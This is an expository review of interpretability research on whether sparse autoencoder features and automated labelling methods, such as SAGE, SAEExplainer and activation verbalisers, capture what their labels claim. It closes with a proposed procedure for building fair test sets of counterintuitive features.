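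### Candidate reasoning features

Several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent reasoning, usually by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with ordinary text. These texts also differ in wording. Models often write "wait" when they abandon an approach, so a feature for the word could look like a feature for backtracking. Wang and colleagues give two inputs that can distinguish these features. The first, "Please wait by the entrance", contains the word but involves no backtracking. The second describes backtracking, with a remark about a blocked route and trying another, but doesn't use "wait".

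Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that researchers would select in this way. Their reasoning texts came from written-out solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems and from a broader set of about 6,000 questions with worked answers. The comparison texts came from a general collection of mostly web text. They cut everything into excerpts of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest value a in each excerpt. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of the pooled standard deviation s:

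d = (ā_reasoning − ā_other) / s

The top 100 features became the candidates. Ma and colleagues repeated this for several models, layers and collections, which gave 22 configurations. Like the screen for position features, the ranking doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the top examples. But "reasoning text" is less precise than distance from a full stop, because it differs from web text in topic, format and tone.

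Changing the text used to select features casts doubt on most candidates. For six combinations of model and layer, Ma and colleagues compared the 100 features selected with the mathematics solutions to the 100 selected with the general questions. The two lists shared between 11 and 32 features. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is more than chance, but a feature for reasoning in general should appear on both.

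Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* when they separated good from bad reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B. Some SAE features divided the two clearly, but 99% of the good texts contained a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Given one good and one bad text, a rule based on the box, the length and whether the reasoning section was closed ranked the good one higher 70% of the time. A classifier that used only the words did so 75% to 83% of the time. Both checks take little compute and don't need the model's internal activity, so it seems sensible to run them before interpreting any feature.

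### Token injection

If a feature represents reasoning, a few typical words should not be enough to activate it. Ma and colleagues tested this by finding the tokens on which each candidate feature had its highest average activation. They inserted three of these tokens into ordinary excerpts, at the front, scattered through the text or in place of other words. In other versions, they inserted short phrases or kept some of the context in which the tokens usually appear. They compared 500 altered excerpts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the largest effect among eight versions.

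The table combines the main experiments' 14 configurations, each with 100 candidates. The third column converts d into a more familiar quantity, assuming for simplicity that the values are normally distributed.

| Class | Cohen's d | Chance that an altered excerpt has a higher value than an unaltered one | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% | 12% |
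| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | below 56% | 26% |

Across these configurations, 45% to 90% of candidates responded to the injected tokens. The range falls to 29% to 75% without the weak class, in which the altered excerpt would win only slightly more than half the time. The effect also varies a lot between models. In Gemma 2, an older family that Ma and colleagues tested separately, at most 8% of candidates were fully token-driven.

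A small response to injected words should not count against a feature. Words such as "therefore" are evidence of reasoning, so even a good detector might respond a little when someone adds them. A better test is whether the words alone raise the feature to the level it reaches on reasoning text. In one configuration of Gemma 3 12B, the median value was 26 on ordinary excerpts, 69 after injection and 144 on reasoning text, so injection closed only about a third of the gap. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which make the words look almost sufficient, but features with very large values dominate those averages. This configuration had the fewest token-driven candidates, so the others may give a clearer result.

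The experiment also used unaltered text as its baseline, rather than text with three unrelated tokens inserted, so some of the effect may come from the disruption of inserting any tokens. In the same Gemma 3 12B configuration, putting the tokens at the front was most effective for 70% of features, and models often process the start of a text unusually.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

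Ma and colleagues then examined the context-dependent features, with up to 20 from each configuration. Gemini 3 Pro searched for texts that would break the label "reasoning":

1. It received the feature's strongest tokens and some reasoning excerpts with the feature's value at each token, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting.
2. It wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning. A text counted as a counterexample if the feature's value rose above half of its maximum on the original reasoning excerpts.
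3. It reworded five of the reasoning excerpts while trying to preserve their meaning. A paraphrase counted if the value stayed below 5% of the maximum.
4. It repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three counterexamples of each kind, and then gave a verdict on the feature.

Ordinary text that activates the feature and reasoning that does not activate it are both separating inputs for the label "reasoning". The first lowers the label's recall, and the second lowers its precision.

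Gemini concluded that feature 4010 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B detects the phrase "First, I need to". A reader would probably label it "arithmetic word problems", because the top examples that Ma and colleagues print are simple sums about marbles, cookies and stamps. But the feature fired just as strongly on a passage about wiping crumbs off a table, and hardly at all when Gemini reworded the marble problem to begin "Start by noting".

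The replacement label may also be incomplete. Gemini gave nearly the same description to feature 13167, whose printed examples are about AI and search queries. If both features responded only to the phrase, they should have the same top examples. Three examples per feature are too few to be sure, but running each feature on the other's examples would show whether the topic also affects activation.

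Gemini examined 248 features from the main experiments and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence in 236 cases. None of the 117 features from three other models qualified either. Some newer explainers run such tests while writing a label. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, texts written from an existing label about web development did not activate the feature.

### Why sparsity might favour cue words

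Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect SAE features to follow cue words. They describe the model's activity on reasoning text as the sum of two parts. One part comes from a cue, such as the word "wait", and always points in the same direction. The other reflects everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and how the problem is divided into steps, and is spread thinly over many directions.

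In this simplified setting, the penalty that keeps an SAE sparse subtracts a fixed amount from every entry and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose the cue has size 10, and the varied part has the same total size but is spread over 100 directions, so its typical entry is about 1. If the penalty subtracts 2, the cue falls to 8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. Almost all the small entries become zero, and the varied part keeps only about 1% of its squared size if its entries are normally distributed. Ma and colleagues prove that this surviving share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and they prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

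The argument explains how a feature could separate reasoning from other text while responding only to a word. It doesn't show that SAEs must miss reasoning, because it assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts have in common. If the model also had a direction that was active whenever it reasoned, regardless of wording, the same penalty would preserve that direction as easily as it preserves the cue. Whether such a direction exists has to be tested, and Ma and colleagues present the theory only as motivation for their experiments.

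### Whether a sound feature could pass

The result that none of 248 features passed depends partly on how hard the test is. To count as genuine, a feature had to fire reliably on reasoning, ignore the typical phrases and stay stable under any rewording that kept the logic. From the start, few candidates looked likely to pass. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues also selected the 100 features that best ranked reasoning excerpts above ordinary ones. On average, even these ranked a random pair correctly only 67% of the time. A feature that represented reasoning in general should do much better, so the search for counterexamples mostly confirmed a weakness already visible in the rankings.

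Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. In one "non-reasoning" text, a narrator works out whether the car's tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure, which many people would call reasoning. Some paraphrases lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One passage where the writer considers how to answer a question about AI research became a plain statement that generative AI is advancing quickly. A feature for deliberation should not activate on that statement. Ma and colleagues report no separate check, by people or by another model, that the paraphrases preserved the reasoning.

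The search was adaptive, which makes a feature more likely to fail. Suppose that a feature behaved correctly on 90% of the texts written against it. Ten rounds allow 50 attempts of each kind, and the chance that at least three of 50 would succeed is 89%. But Gemini rarely needed that many. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and the average was 2.4. For 31% of them, one round was enough, so at least three of the five attempts of each kind had succeeded. These features failed much more easily than the one in the example. It would still help to know the success rate per attempt and how often similar texts occur in ordinary writing, since a passage crammed with words that strongly activate the feature may be very rare.

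The most serious gap is the lack of a positive control. Ma and colleagues do not report running the procedure on any feature known to represent what its label describes, so readers cannot tell how often a sound feature would fail. If sound features failed nine times in ten, a failure would hardly change the odds that a feature was unsound. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, mentions work that links SAE features to specified variables in a reinforcement-learning task. Features like those might make suitable controls because the task determines the right answer, rather than someone's reading of the examples.

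Some evidence suggests that a feature can at least partly pass such a test. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B's activity averaged over whole stretches of text instead of at single tokens. After they removed the typical cue words, one of these SAEs still detected 66% of the passages with backtracking, while two token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. This test was milder because nobody adapted the texts to defeat a particular feature. But the result suggests that the model's activity carries information about backtracking beyond the cue words, and that the failures may stem in large part from using SAEs that read one token at a time.

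A feature can also fail to activate on a paraphrase because of the SAE itself. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of features, those with the highest values. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) shows with GPT-2 that a rare feature can miss this cutoff after a rewording that preserves the sentence's content. A tester could check the feature's value before the cutoff is applied to see whether it collapsed or only just fell short.

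A verdict of genuine or not genuine also hides features that partly track reasoning. In the invented example below, a feature's average value depends on both whether a text contains a cue phrase and whether it contains reasoning.

| | Cue phrase | No cue phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 100 | 4 |
| No reasoning | 60 | 0 |

If 100 is also the feature's maximum, it would fail, because 60 is above half of the maximum and 4 is below 5% of it. The cue matters more, adding 78 on average ((96 + 60) / 2), while reasoning adds 22 ((40 + 4) / 2), nearly all of it when the cue is present. "The cue phrase, especially in reasoning" would be a better label than either half alone. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out such mixed features, or reasoning spread over many features.

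Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the candidate features while Gemma 3 12B answered difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 38% to between 14% and 33%. This is weak evidence about the labels, because a strong enough push in almost any direction can damage a model's answers. They do not treat steering as a reliable sign of what a feature represents.

Individual counterexamples matter more than the overall verdict when building test cases. The passage about wiping the table is good evidence against reading feature 4010 as "arithmetic word problems", even if no feature in any model could pass the full procedure.

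### Hard negatives chosen by similarity

Writing new texts for every feature is slow, and the texts may be unnatural. A tester can instead search an existing collection for hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. EleutherAI recommends this because randomly chosen silent passages favour labels that are too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also uses negative sentences similar to the ones that activate the feature. These sentences falsified labels more effectively and exposed a tendency in existing labelling methods to produce labels that are too broad.

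For the dateline feature, the label "place names" scored about 97% on 50 top examples and 50 random silent tokens. If a similarity search had chosen the silent tokens instead, and 40 of them were place names from later in a text, the label would be wrong on all 40 and its score would drop to 60%. The correct label, "the first ten tokens", would still score 100%.

The kind of similarity used in the search also matters. For feature 4010, a search for passages with a similar meaning would find other sums about marbles and cookies, many of them without the phrase "First, I need to". Those passages would count against the label "arithmetic word problems" but wouldn't test the phrase label. A search for similar wording might find "First, you need to", which would test the phrase label but not the arithmetic one. A test author who doesn't know the right answer in advance would need both searches.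 EleutherAI also suggests replacing the tokens the feature fires on with synonyms it doesn't fire on, to check whether a label that names a group of words is precise enough.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* chooses its harder passages by similarity of feature direction instead of similarity of text. This needs no judgement about what the text means, but two features with similar directions may not have similar top examples. If the examples differ, a reader misled by the obvious topic may easily reject the passages.

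Hard negatives can only show what a label wrongly includes, however a tester finds them. To find what the label misses, the tester also has to sample passages where the feature fires at lower values.

Some of the drop in score on hard negatives could come from a rater that struggles to tell close passages apart even with a correct label, so the drop doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. Testing features with known answers would help separate the two explanations. If the scores of their correct labels fell as much as those of wrong labels, the hard negatives would be harder to judge but no better at exposing a wrong label.

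## How explainers perform when the obvious label is wrong

No published benchmark seems to consist only of counterintuitive cases from real language models. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from studies that checked labels for ordinary features, and from experiments in which researchers taught one model unusual facts and had a second model read those facts from the first model's internal activity. A wrong label in these studies may have a more mundane cause than the explainer giving the answer a person would expect.

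An explainer may give the obvious but wrong label because it lacks the evidence that rules that label out, because it is too weak to work out the right rule from the evidence, or because it is biased towards the expected answer. Researchers can test for the first two causes by changing only the texts or only the explainer. Evidence was missing if the same explainer finds the right label from different texts, and ability was lacking if a stronger explainer finds it from the same texts. Bias is harder to establish, because the explainer must have enough evidence and ability and still give the obvious label. OpenAI's neuron puzzles came close to showing this, because GPT-4 found the right rules once the same evidence was laid out differently.

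### Well-scored labels on new text

The audit by Huang and colleagues concerns old models, but few later studies checked labels as thoroughly. In the audit, 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8 had a mean precision of only 0.64 and a mean recall of 0.50. To measure precision, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that a label covered and write a sentence around each. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it.

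The labels had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.56, while labels assigned to random neurons scored zero. But among these 300 labels, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. Any correlation within such a narrow range of scores is bound to be weak, but OpenAI's score evidently couldn't distinguish the better labels among the highest-scoring ones. Label scores can also be too low. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes SAE features whose labels scored 0.6 or less, even though the features reliably fired on newly written passages and mostly looked interpretable to the researchers.

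For two of the neurons in the audit, the obvious label seems to be wrong. GPT-4 labelled one "days of the week", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it often didn't fire on days that did not follow "on". The preceding "on" therefore seems to matter more than whether the word is a day. It can't be the whole rule, though, if this is the neuron that also fired on "every Wednesday", as it probably is. The other neuron was labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues took sentences such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and replaced the adjective with its opposite, in this case "drastic", and the neuron fired about as strongly. It may respond to the size of a change, whether large or small.

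Huang and colleagues read 100 labels that had missed some firing inputs and found at least six where the neuron also fired on opposites. More often, the missed inputs formed a coherent group unrelated to the label, which suggests that the neuron responded to several unrelated things. GPT-4 may have described only one of them because it never received examples of the others. Missing evidence is the most likely cause of most of these failures, but the researchers did not test this by giving GPT-4 the missed inputs and checking whether its labels improved.

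The researchers also tested whether neurons play the causal role that their labels suggest. For example, a group of neurons might have labels about years. While the model reads "The year after 2023 is", the researchers replace those neurons' values with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by how closely their firing followed the concept had a much larger effect, so the labels had missed more useful neurons. Even so, the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. Part of the failure therefore comes from explaining neurons one at a time, which no explainer could fix.

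### Patterns that explainers overlook

*DECODE* is more recent and concerns SAE features, which should be easier to describe. Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each labelled all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Three interpretability researchers then inspected some of the features and sorted them into categories. The labels for a "missed syntax" feature leave out a surface pattern in its examples, such as a shared prefix, while those for a "missed context" feature leave out a shared topic, domain or tone. A classifier extended each researcher's judgements to the remaining features.

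| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Missed syntax, judged by hand | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Missed context, judged by hand | 2 | 3 | 2 |

(The few features not in the table divide a concept with another feature in an arbitrary way.)

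The two "missed" categories together cover 5% to 9% of features, depending on the expert, but this range is only a rough guide, and the split between the categories is close to useless. Each total is based on at most six features that an expert had examined, and the classifier worked from summary statistics such as label scores, not from the text. On 233 features that one of the system's developers also judged, the classifier's labels did much worse than the experts' own.

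In these failures, the overlooked pattern was visible in the examples. The experts and Llama saw the same 20 texts per feature, drawn from the whole range of its values. (The other two explainers' labels came from Neuronpedia and were based on different inputs.) Llama's failures are therefore unlikely to be due to missing evidence, and more likely to reflect weak ability or a bias towards topics. People may share that bias, since one expert remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones.

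The categories probably leave out the hardest cases. If every example of a feature fits the obvious reading, and that reading is wrong only on texts where the feature does not fire, an expert who reads the examples will tend to call the feature well explained. The experts had label scores, but these used random passages where the feature did not fire, and they had little influence on the experts' decisions. One expert asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the feature fired.

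*DECODE* also measures how far the three explainers agree. It splits each label into phrases and groups similar phrases together. Let m be the number of explainers that contributed to a group, and w the group's total weight, where each explainer has a weight of 1 to divide among its phrases. The agreement score for a feature is

S = (1/3) Σ w(m − 1)/2

summed over the groups. If all three explainers write only "place names", there is one group with m = 3 and w = 3, so S = 1. If two write "place names" and the third writes something else, S is 1/3. The invented dateline feature could easily get a perfect score for the wrong label, because explainers that share an expectation will make the same mistake. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on fewer than 1% of features. If they are always wrong on the same features, the figure is 20%.

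The main results include individual cases in which the explainers agreed on a wrong label, but no count of how often this happened. For feature 582, the agreed phrase was "careful examination of records". An expert who could find no concept in the examples tried this phrase, found several mismatches and rejected it. Another expert, who read the agreed phrases before the examples, later accepted three labels they had first rejected. The researchers attribute these reversals to anchoring, though one reversal may have been right, because the agreed phrase was "missing" and the examples contained wording such as "citation omitted".

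### Missing newlines and narrow triggers

One set of wrong labels was caused by missing examples. Puri and colleagues, who developed the FADE measures, generated their own labels for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. They had split their text collection into sentences, which removed the line breaks. This left no real examples for features that fire on newlines, so no explainer could have labeled them correctly from that material. Working from unrelated sentences, the explainer labeled feature 3286 "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values".

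Neuronpedia's label for the same feature, "function definitions in a programming context", was also wrong. Its explainer had evidence that the other one lacked, because its examples showed what made the feature fire. Code is full of line breaks, and a reader who saw them mostly in code might well settle on the topic and ignore the layout. The explainer may well have been biased towards the expected answer, but it might also have had trouble with invisible characters. Showing each newline as a visible symbol would be an easy way to find out. Puri and colleagues found similar errors for indentation and for the special token that opens a text.

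Some of their other labels are too broad because they name a word when the feature responds to that word only in a particular context. One feature fires on the phrase "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Another had a label about the token "self" in object-oriented programming, though many occurrences of "self" did not activate it. A third was labeled "Word 'make' in different forms, expressions and concepts", which doesn't specify which uses activate the feature.

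The explainer's instructions may partly explain its errors. They were to focus on the highlighted tokens and ignore the wider sentence unless absolutely necessary. An explainer that follows them will write "belt" even if every example contains "under his belt". A test of explainers should therefore report the instructions along with the model. Otherwise, readers could think an explainer was unable to find the right label when it was only following its instructions.

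Puri and colleagues also varied the explainer and the number of examples separately. They measured clarity, which is high if texts written from a label activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.

| What changed | Clarity of labels for SAE features |
|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 |
| Explainer: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 |
| Explainer: GPT-4o mini | 0.58 |
| Explainer: GPT-4o | 0.61 |
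| 5 examples | 0.56 |
| 15 examples | 0.57 |
| 50 examples | 0.60 |

A stronger explainer did better, so some of the failures were due to weak ability. Giving the explainer ten times as many examples raised clarity by only 0.04. All the examples came from the 1,000 texts on which the feature fired most strongly, so the extra ones were more evidence of the same kind. To rule out a label such as "belt", the explainer needs a sentence about a leather belt on which the feature does not fire, and the top examples include only texts on which it does.

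### The verbaliser's knowledge and the target's

Some explainers, called verbalisers, read a target model's internal activity instead of example texts. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalisers report anything that the input text doesn't already reveal. (The ICML 2026 version is titled *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*.) They examined two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes copies the activity at one token into the verbaliser while the verbaliser reads a short prompt. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activity, and gives it one layer's activity at every token.

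The first questions came from earlier work, such as the currency of a country or the sport an athlete plays. In the main experiments, the verbaliser was based on the same model as the target, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B. For comparison, the same model also answered from the original text alone, without access to the target's activity. With Llama, LIT averaged 64%, Patchscopes 38% and the text-only model 64%. With Ministral, LIT averaged 61%, Patchscopes 27% and the text-only model 68%. A verbaliser could therefore do well on these questions by working out what the text was about and answering from its own knowledge.

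Li and colleagues tested whether the questions could be answered by recovering the input text. They trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activity in one layer, then had a language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question. The result doesn't prove that LIT works the same way, but LIT's good answers on these tasks are no evidence that it works differently.

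To separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, the researchers invented people and trained only the target on biographies and interviews about them. Each person had six attributes, including a country and a favourite sport. In the original version, these fitted the stereotype suggested by the person's name, while in a second version the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer predicted them. The verbaliser received the target's activity on "My name is [name]" and had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for [name]".

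This comes close to the test that feature explainers need. The stereotype corresponds to the obvious reading, the shuffled people to the counterintuitive cases, and the original people to the matched controls. LIT named the right country 72% of the time for the original people and 3% of the time for the shuffled people. The next table compares LIT's answers for the shuffled people with what the target had learned and with the original, stereotyped attributes.

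| Attribute | Agrees with what the target learned | Agrees with the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 3% | 94% |
| Favourite food | 3% | 17% |
| Favourite drink | 0% | 3% |
| Favourite music | 6% | 49% |
| Favourite sport | 8% | 36% |
| Favourite board game | 1% | 42% |

The verbaliser evidently based its answers on the name. It gave the stereotyped country 94% of the time, compared with 72% when the target had learned the stereotyped countries, so the target's training seems to have contributed little to these answers.

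In a third version, the names and attributes were entirely made up, such as a person from "Lumina" who liked a dish called "Braiseroast". Both methods scored zero on every attribute. The target had learned the facts, since it could complete sentences about these people with accuracies from 50% for board games to 92% for music.

A model can learn a fact without that fact being present in its activity whenever a name appears. The target may not have retrieved a person's favourite dish while processing "My name is", particularly as the experiments used only layers 1 to 15. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the attributes from layer 15, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. The classifiers were right 18% to 38% of the time on people they had not seen. Guessing among ten equally common values would be right about 10% of the time, so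 the classifiers did better than chance, but their low accuracy suggests that the facts were weakly represented or hard to extract.

The zero on fantasy people could therefore reflect missing evidence. The shuffled people give better but still incomplete evidence of bias. A verbaliser that has to complete the sentence without useful information from the activity will fall back on its prior. The experiment shows that it presents this guess as a reading of the target, which is already a fault in an explainer. It doesn't show that the verbaliser would make the same guess if the activity clearly contradicted it.

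In another experiment, the verbaliser had information about the fantasy people and the target did not. A faithful verbaliser should then have had nothing to report, but LIT's average accuracy across the six attributes was 27%, compared with 24% when both models had the information. For Patchscopes, the two averages were 37% and 35%. Some of these correct answers must be luck because there were so few possible answers, and Patchscopes counts as correct if any of its many attempts contains the answer. Still, both methods did about as well when the target lacked the information as when it had it.

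The results with mismatched models look more like weak ability. When Ministral had to read Llama's activity, LIT's accuracy was between 0% and 20% on the six original kinds of question. Ministral could answer most of them from the text, so it apparently failed because it could not read Llama's activity well enough.

Li and colleagues worked with 8-billion-parameter models, so their results may not apply to newer systems. In the natural language autoencoders mentioned earlier, a second model must rebuild the activity from the description, which should encourage descriptions that contain real information about the target. But activity also encodes much of the input text, so a good summary of the text might be enough to rebuild much of the activity. Li and colleagues propose a suitable check, which is to find questions that the target and the verbaliser answer differently from the text alone,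 then see whether the target's activity changes the verbaliser's answer.

### Explainers that run their own experiments

If missing evidence causes many wrong labels, an explainer should improve when it can gather more. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an explainer that does this for SAE features:

1. GPT-5 reads ten top examples and proposes four possible explanations.
2. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the feature, and the system measures the feature's value on it.
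3. Depending on the result, GPT-5 accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it or tries another text.
4. When every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, GPT-5 combines the accepted ones into a label.

The baseline used Neuronpedia's usual method with the same GPT-5 and examples, but no experiments. The researchers tested 40 features in each of three models. Generative accuracy measures whether texts written from a label activate the feature, and predictive accuracy measures how well the label predicts the feature's values on other text. The figures are averages over four layers.

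| Model | Generative accuracy, baseline | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, baseline | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

This is probably the strongest sign that explainers fail for lack of evidence, because the model and the starting examples were the same. SAGE also spent far more computation on each feature and considered several explanations, so the experiments may not account for all of the improvement. Generative accuracy roughly doubled, while predictive accuracy rose much less. One likely reason is that SAGE bases its test texts on its own explanations. These texts are good at exposing a label that is too broad, but they will rarely reveal a trigger that none of the four explanations mentioned. FIND's agents had a similar problem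 when they chose inputs without seeing examples first.

In one published example, the baseline described a Qwen3-4B feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE's experiments showed that the feature did not respond to "won't" or "don't", so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". In another example, a Gemma feature responded to locks in program code, such as a mutex, but not to a sentence about the lock on a door. For a GPT-OSS feature, the baseline named land-based habitats, ecosystems and animals, but SAGE found that the feature mainly responded to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it.

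In each case, the baseline's label was broader than the feature or vague about its limits. The "terrestrial" feature is the most interesting because its obvious reading is a topic, while its actual trigger is close to a spelling. Ten passages that all contain "terrestrial" fit both readings, so an explainer that answers "habitats" is choosing the reading most people would choose, without enough evidence to rule out the other. It is hard to separate the effects of missing evidence and human expectation here, because expectation fills gaps in the evidence. Han and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how common such features are.

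### Training on activation feedback

*SAEExplainer* uses activation tests as a training signal instead. The explainer is a language model that receives only a feature's direction, which the researchers add to its internal activity while it reads a fixed prompt. It first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, including their mistakes. For new features, it then writes several candidate labels, and another model writes a set of texts T for each. The score of a label e is the highest value a that the feature reaches on any of them:

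s(e) = max a(t), for t in T

The best-scoring label becomes the preferred answer, and the rejected answer is usually a plausible label with a clearly lower score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the explainer to make the preferred label more likely and the rejected one less likely. The researchers repeat this once with new labels from the improved explainer.

The table gives generative accuracy on features that the explainer did not see in training, for two layers of each model.

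| Model | Activation Oracles | Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini | Neuronpedia, better of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% and 27% | 21% and 28% | 40% and 49% | 46% and 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% and 22% | 34% and 28% | 56% and 50% | 58% and 52% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30% and 10% | 38% and 16% | 44% and 19% | 54% and 27% |

(Activation Oracles are verbalisers trained to answer questions about a model's activity.)

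The trained explainer beat the best alternative by 3 to 9 points. In the Gemma 2 9B and Llama layers, replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger model raised scores much more, by about 20 points. If Neuronpedia gave its explainers similar examples, much of the apparent preference for vague, expected labels in older data was due to weak explainer models. Activation Oracles did worse than even the GPT-4o mini labels in all six layers, so access to internal activity did not guarantee a better description.

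SAEExplainer has an advantage on generative accuracy because its training rewards nearly the same thing. On the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which checks whether a label separates activating from non-activating sentences, it scored between 2 points below and 9 points above the best alternative. But training on feedback clearly improved on imitation. In one Llama layer, the first round of DPO raised the input score by 20 points over the version trained only on Neuronpedia's labels.

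The reward depends only on the text with the highest value, which is a weakness in counterintuitive cases. A label that names one reliable trigger can win even if it misses most of what the feature does. Puri and colleagues give an example of an explainer that learned from a narrow score. The explainer was trained on labels that did well in simulation, and it described a Llama neuron as responding to names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna". Such names did activate the neuron, and the label scored 0.77. But the label's purity was close to zero, because the neuron also fired on certain uses of "is" and on patterns in code.

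In an example from *SAEExplainer*, GPT-5 labeled a feature in Llama 3.1 8B "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s.'" A sentence written to fit this label, about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report, did not activate the feature. The paper's trained explainer wrote that the feature responds to film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence with three invented titles of this kind, including "The Dog Hates Mondays", activated it at 12.4, compared with a maximum of 3.0 in Neuronpedia's stored examples.

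GPT-5's label is too broad, since "hates" is also a third-person verb. If all the examples GPT-5 received contained "Hates", its label went well beyond them by covering a whole grammatical category, which looks like a bias towards general rules. If some examples contained other verbs, the feature fires on more than the new label covers. The high value might also mean that Neuronpedia's stored examples missed the feature's strongest triggers, so GPT-5 lacked important evidence, or that the two values are on different scales.

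The new label may also contain an obvious but wrong reading. "Hates" with a capital letter occurs mostly in titles, so a feature that responds only to the capitalised word would still have film titles among its top examples. The sentence that activated the feature contained both the word and the titles, so it can't show which of them the feature responds to. Testing the feature on "HATES" on a protest sign, "Hates" at the start of a diary entry and a film called "The Dog Loves Mondays" would begin to separate the two explanations.

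## Building a test set that is large enough and fair

The protest sign, the diary entry and the invented film title would test one reading of one feature. To compare explainers, a tester needs a hundred or more features with that kind of evidence, and a careless way of choosing them can decide the comparison in advance. Nobody seems to have run the following procedure from start to finish, but most of its steps have a precedent:

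1. Screen a model's features with a rule that ignores every explainer's output, such as correlation with position or a strongly negative logit effect.
2. Show several people the top examples and nothing else, and have each write a label alone. Keep the feature if most of them agree on a reading that the screen gives reason to doubt.
3. Work out the actual function from independent tests, write it down as a rule, and check the rule on fresh text.
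4. Write separating inputs of both kinds, some that the obvious reading wrongly covers and some that it misses.
5. Find a matched control for each case and put it through the same tests.
6. Fix the evidence, the answer key and the scoring before running any explainer.

The readers should not be the people who work out a feature's function. Someone who knows that a feature tracks position will notice position in its examples. The experts in *DECODE* also sometimes changed their minds after reading other labels.

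### Screening without looking at labels

A test set built from visibly wrong labels would be unfair to the explainer that wrote them, though such labels are convenient to collect. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote Neuronpedia's label for feature 4341, which stands out because it covers far too little text. A set built from similar finds would be a collection of GPT-4o mini's mistakes. Suppose two explainers each label 60% of features correctly and make their errors independently. On the features that the first one got wrong, it would score 0% and the second would score 60%, although they are equally accurate overall.

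Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias in tests of language understanding. They used each of 18 models, all now long out of date, in turn as an adversary. They removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer using the adversary's internal activity, then tested every model on the rest. On one dataset, which tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

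The questions became harder for every model, but especially for those that came from the same pretrained model as the adversary. These fell several places in the ranking unless they were already near the bottom. They were trained separately from the adversary, so a tester who selects one explainer's failures is probably also being unfair to other explainers that come from the same pretrained model.

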